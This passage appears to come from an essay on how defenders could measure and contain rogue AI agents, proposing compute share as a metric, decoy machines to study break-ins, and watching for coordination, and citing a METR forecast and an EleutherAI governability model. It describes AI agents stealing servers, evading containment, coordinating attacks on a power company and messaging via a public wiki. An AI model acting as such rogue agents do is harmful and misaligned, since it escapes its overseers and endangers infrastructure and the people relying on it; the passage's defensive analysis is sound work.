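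Defenders have an advantage as long as AI companies keep their best models private, because they can use those models to find and fix flaws before any rogue agent has an equally good one. This argument doesn't cover rogue agents inside the companies. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes quotes the evaluator METR as expecting rogue deployments there to become substantially more robust within months. The forecast suggests that the relevant abilities are improving quickly, though it isn't evidence about agents on other people's machines.

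### What defenders could measure

The share of computing power that rogue agents control would be a more informative measure than the number of copies. The botnet of two million household devices could run about 133,000 copies of a small model, but a thousand copies, each occupying a stolen server with eight data-centre chips, would have 200 times the botnet's computing power. Tolerating the rogue population is easier to defend if its share stays tiny, but if the share keeps rising, containment is failing, whatever the number of copies.

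*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, uses a similar measure, the share of all AI labour that is uncooperative. The paper sets the danger line at 10%, a level it calls somewhat arbitrary. In the model's good outcomes, the share stays low permanently, so measuring it occasionally would not be enough.

To track capability per copy, defenders could set up decoy machines and study the agents that break in. They could record which models the agents use, how long each break-in takes and whether the flaws they exploit are old or newly discovered. If the agents caught in 2028 still depend on flaws from 2026, the population is probably becoming less dangerous. Defenders would have to use both poorly protected and well protected decoys, because the two could show opposite trends.

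A thousand AI copies that steal separately are a nuisance, but they could cause an emergency if they attacked the same power company together. They may not need an operator to coordinate them, and OpenAI's agents have already used a public wiki to exchange messages. Signs of coordination would include shared money, division of work and simultaneous attacks. But agents that communicate are also easier to infiltrate, as CrowdStrike showed when it added its own servers to Sality's network.

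These measurements might be inconclusive early on. In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour often differs between good and bad futures, but often only slightly. Defenders who wait for an unmistakable trend could lose much of the time when the population is still small enough to remove.
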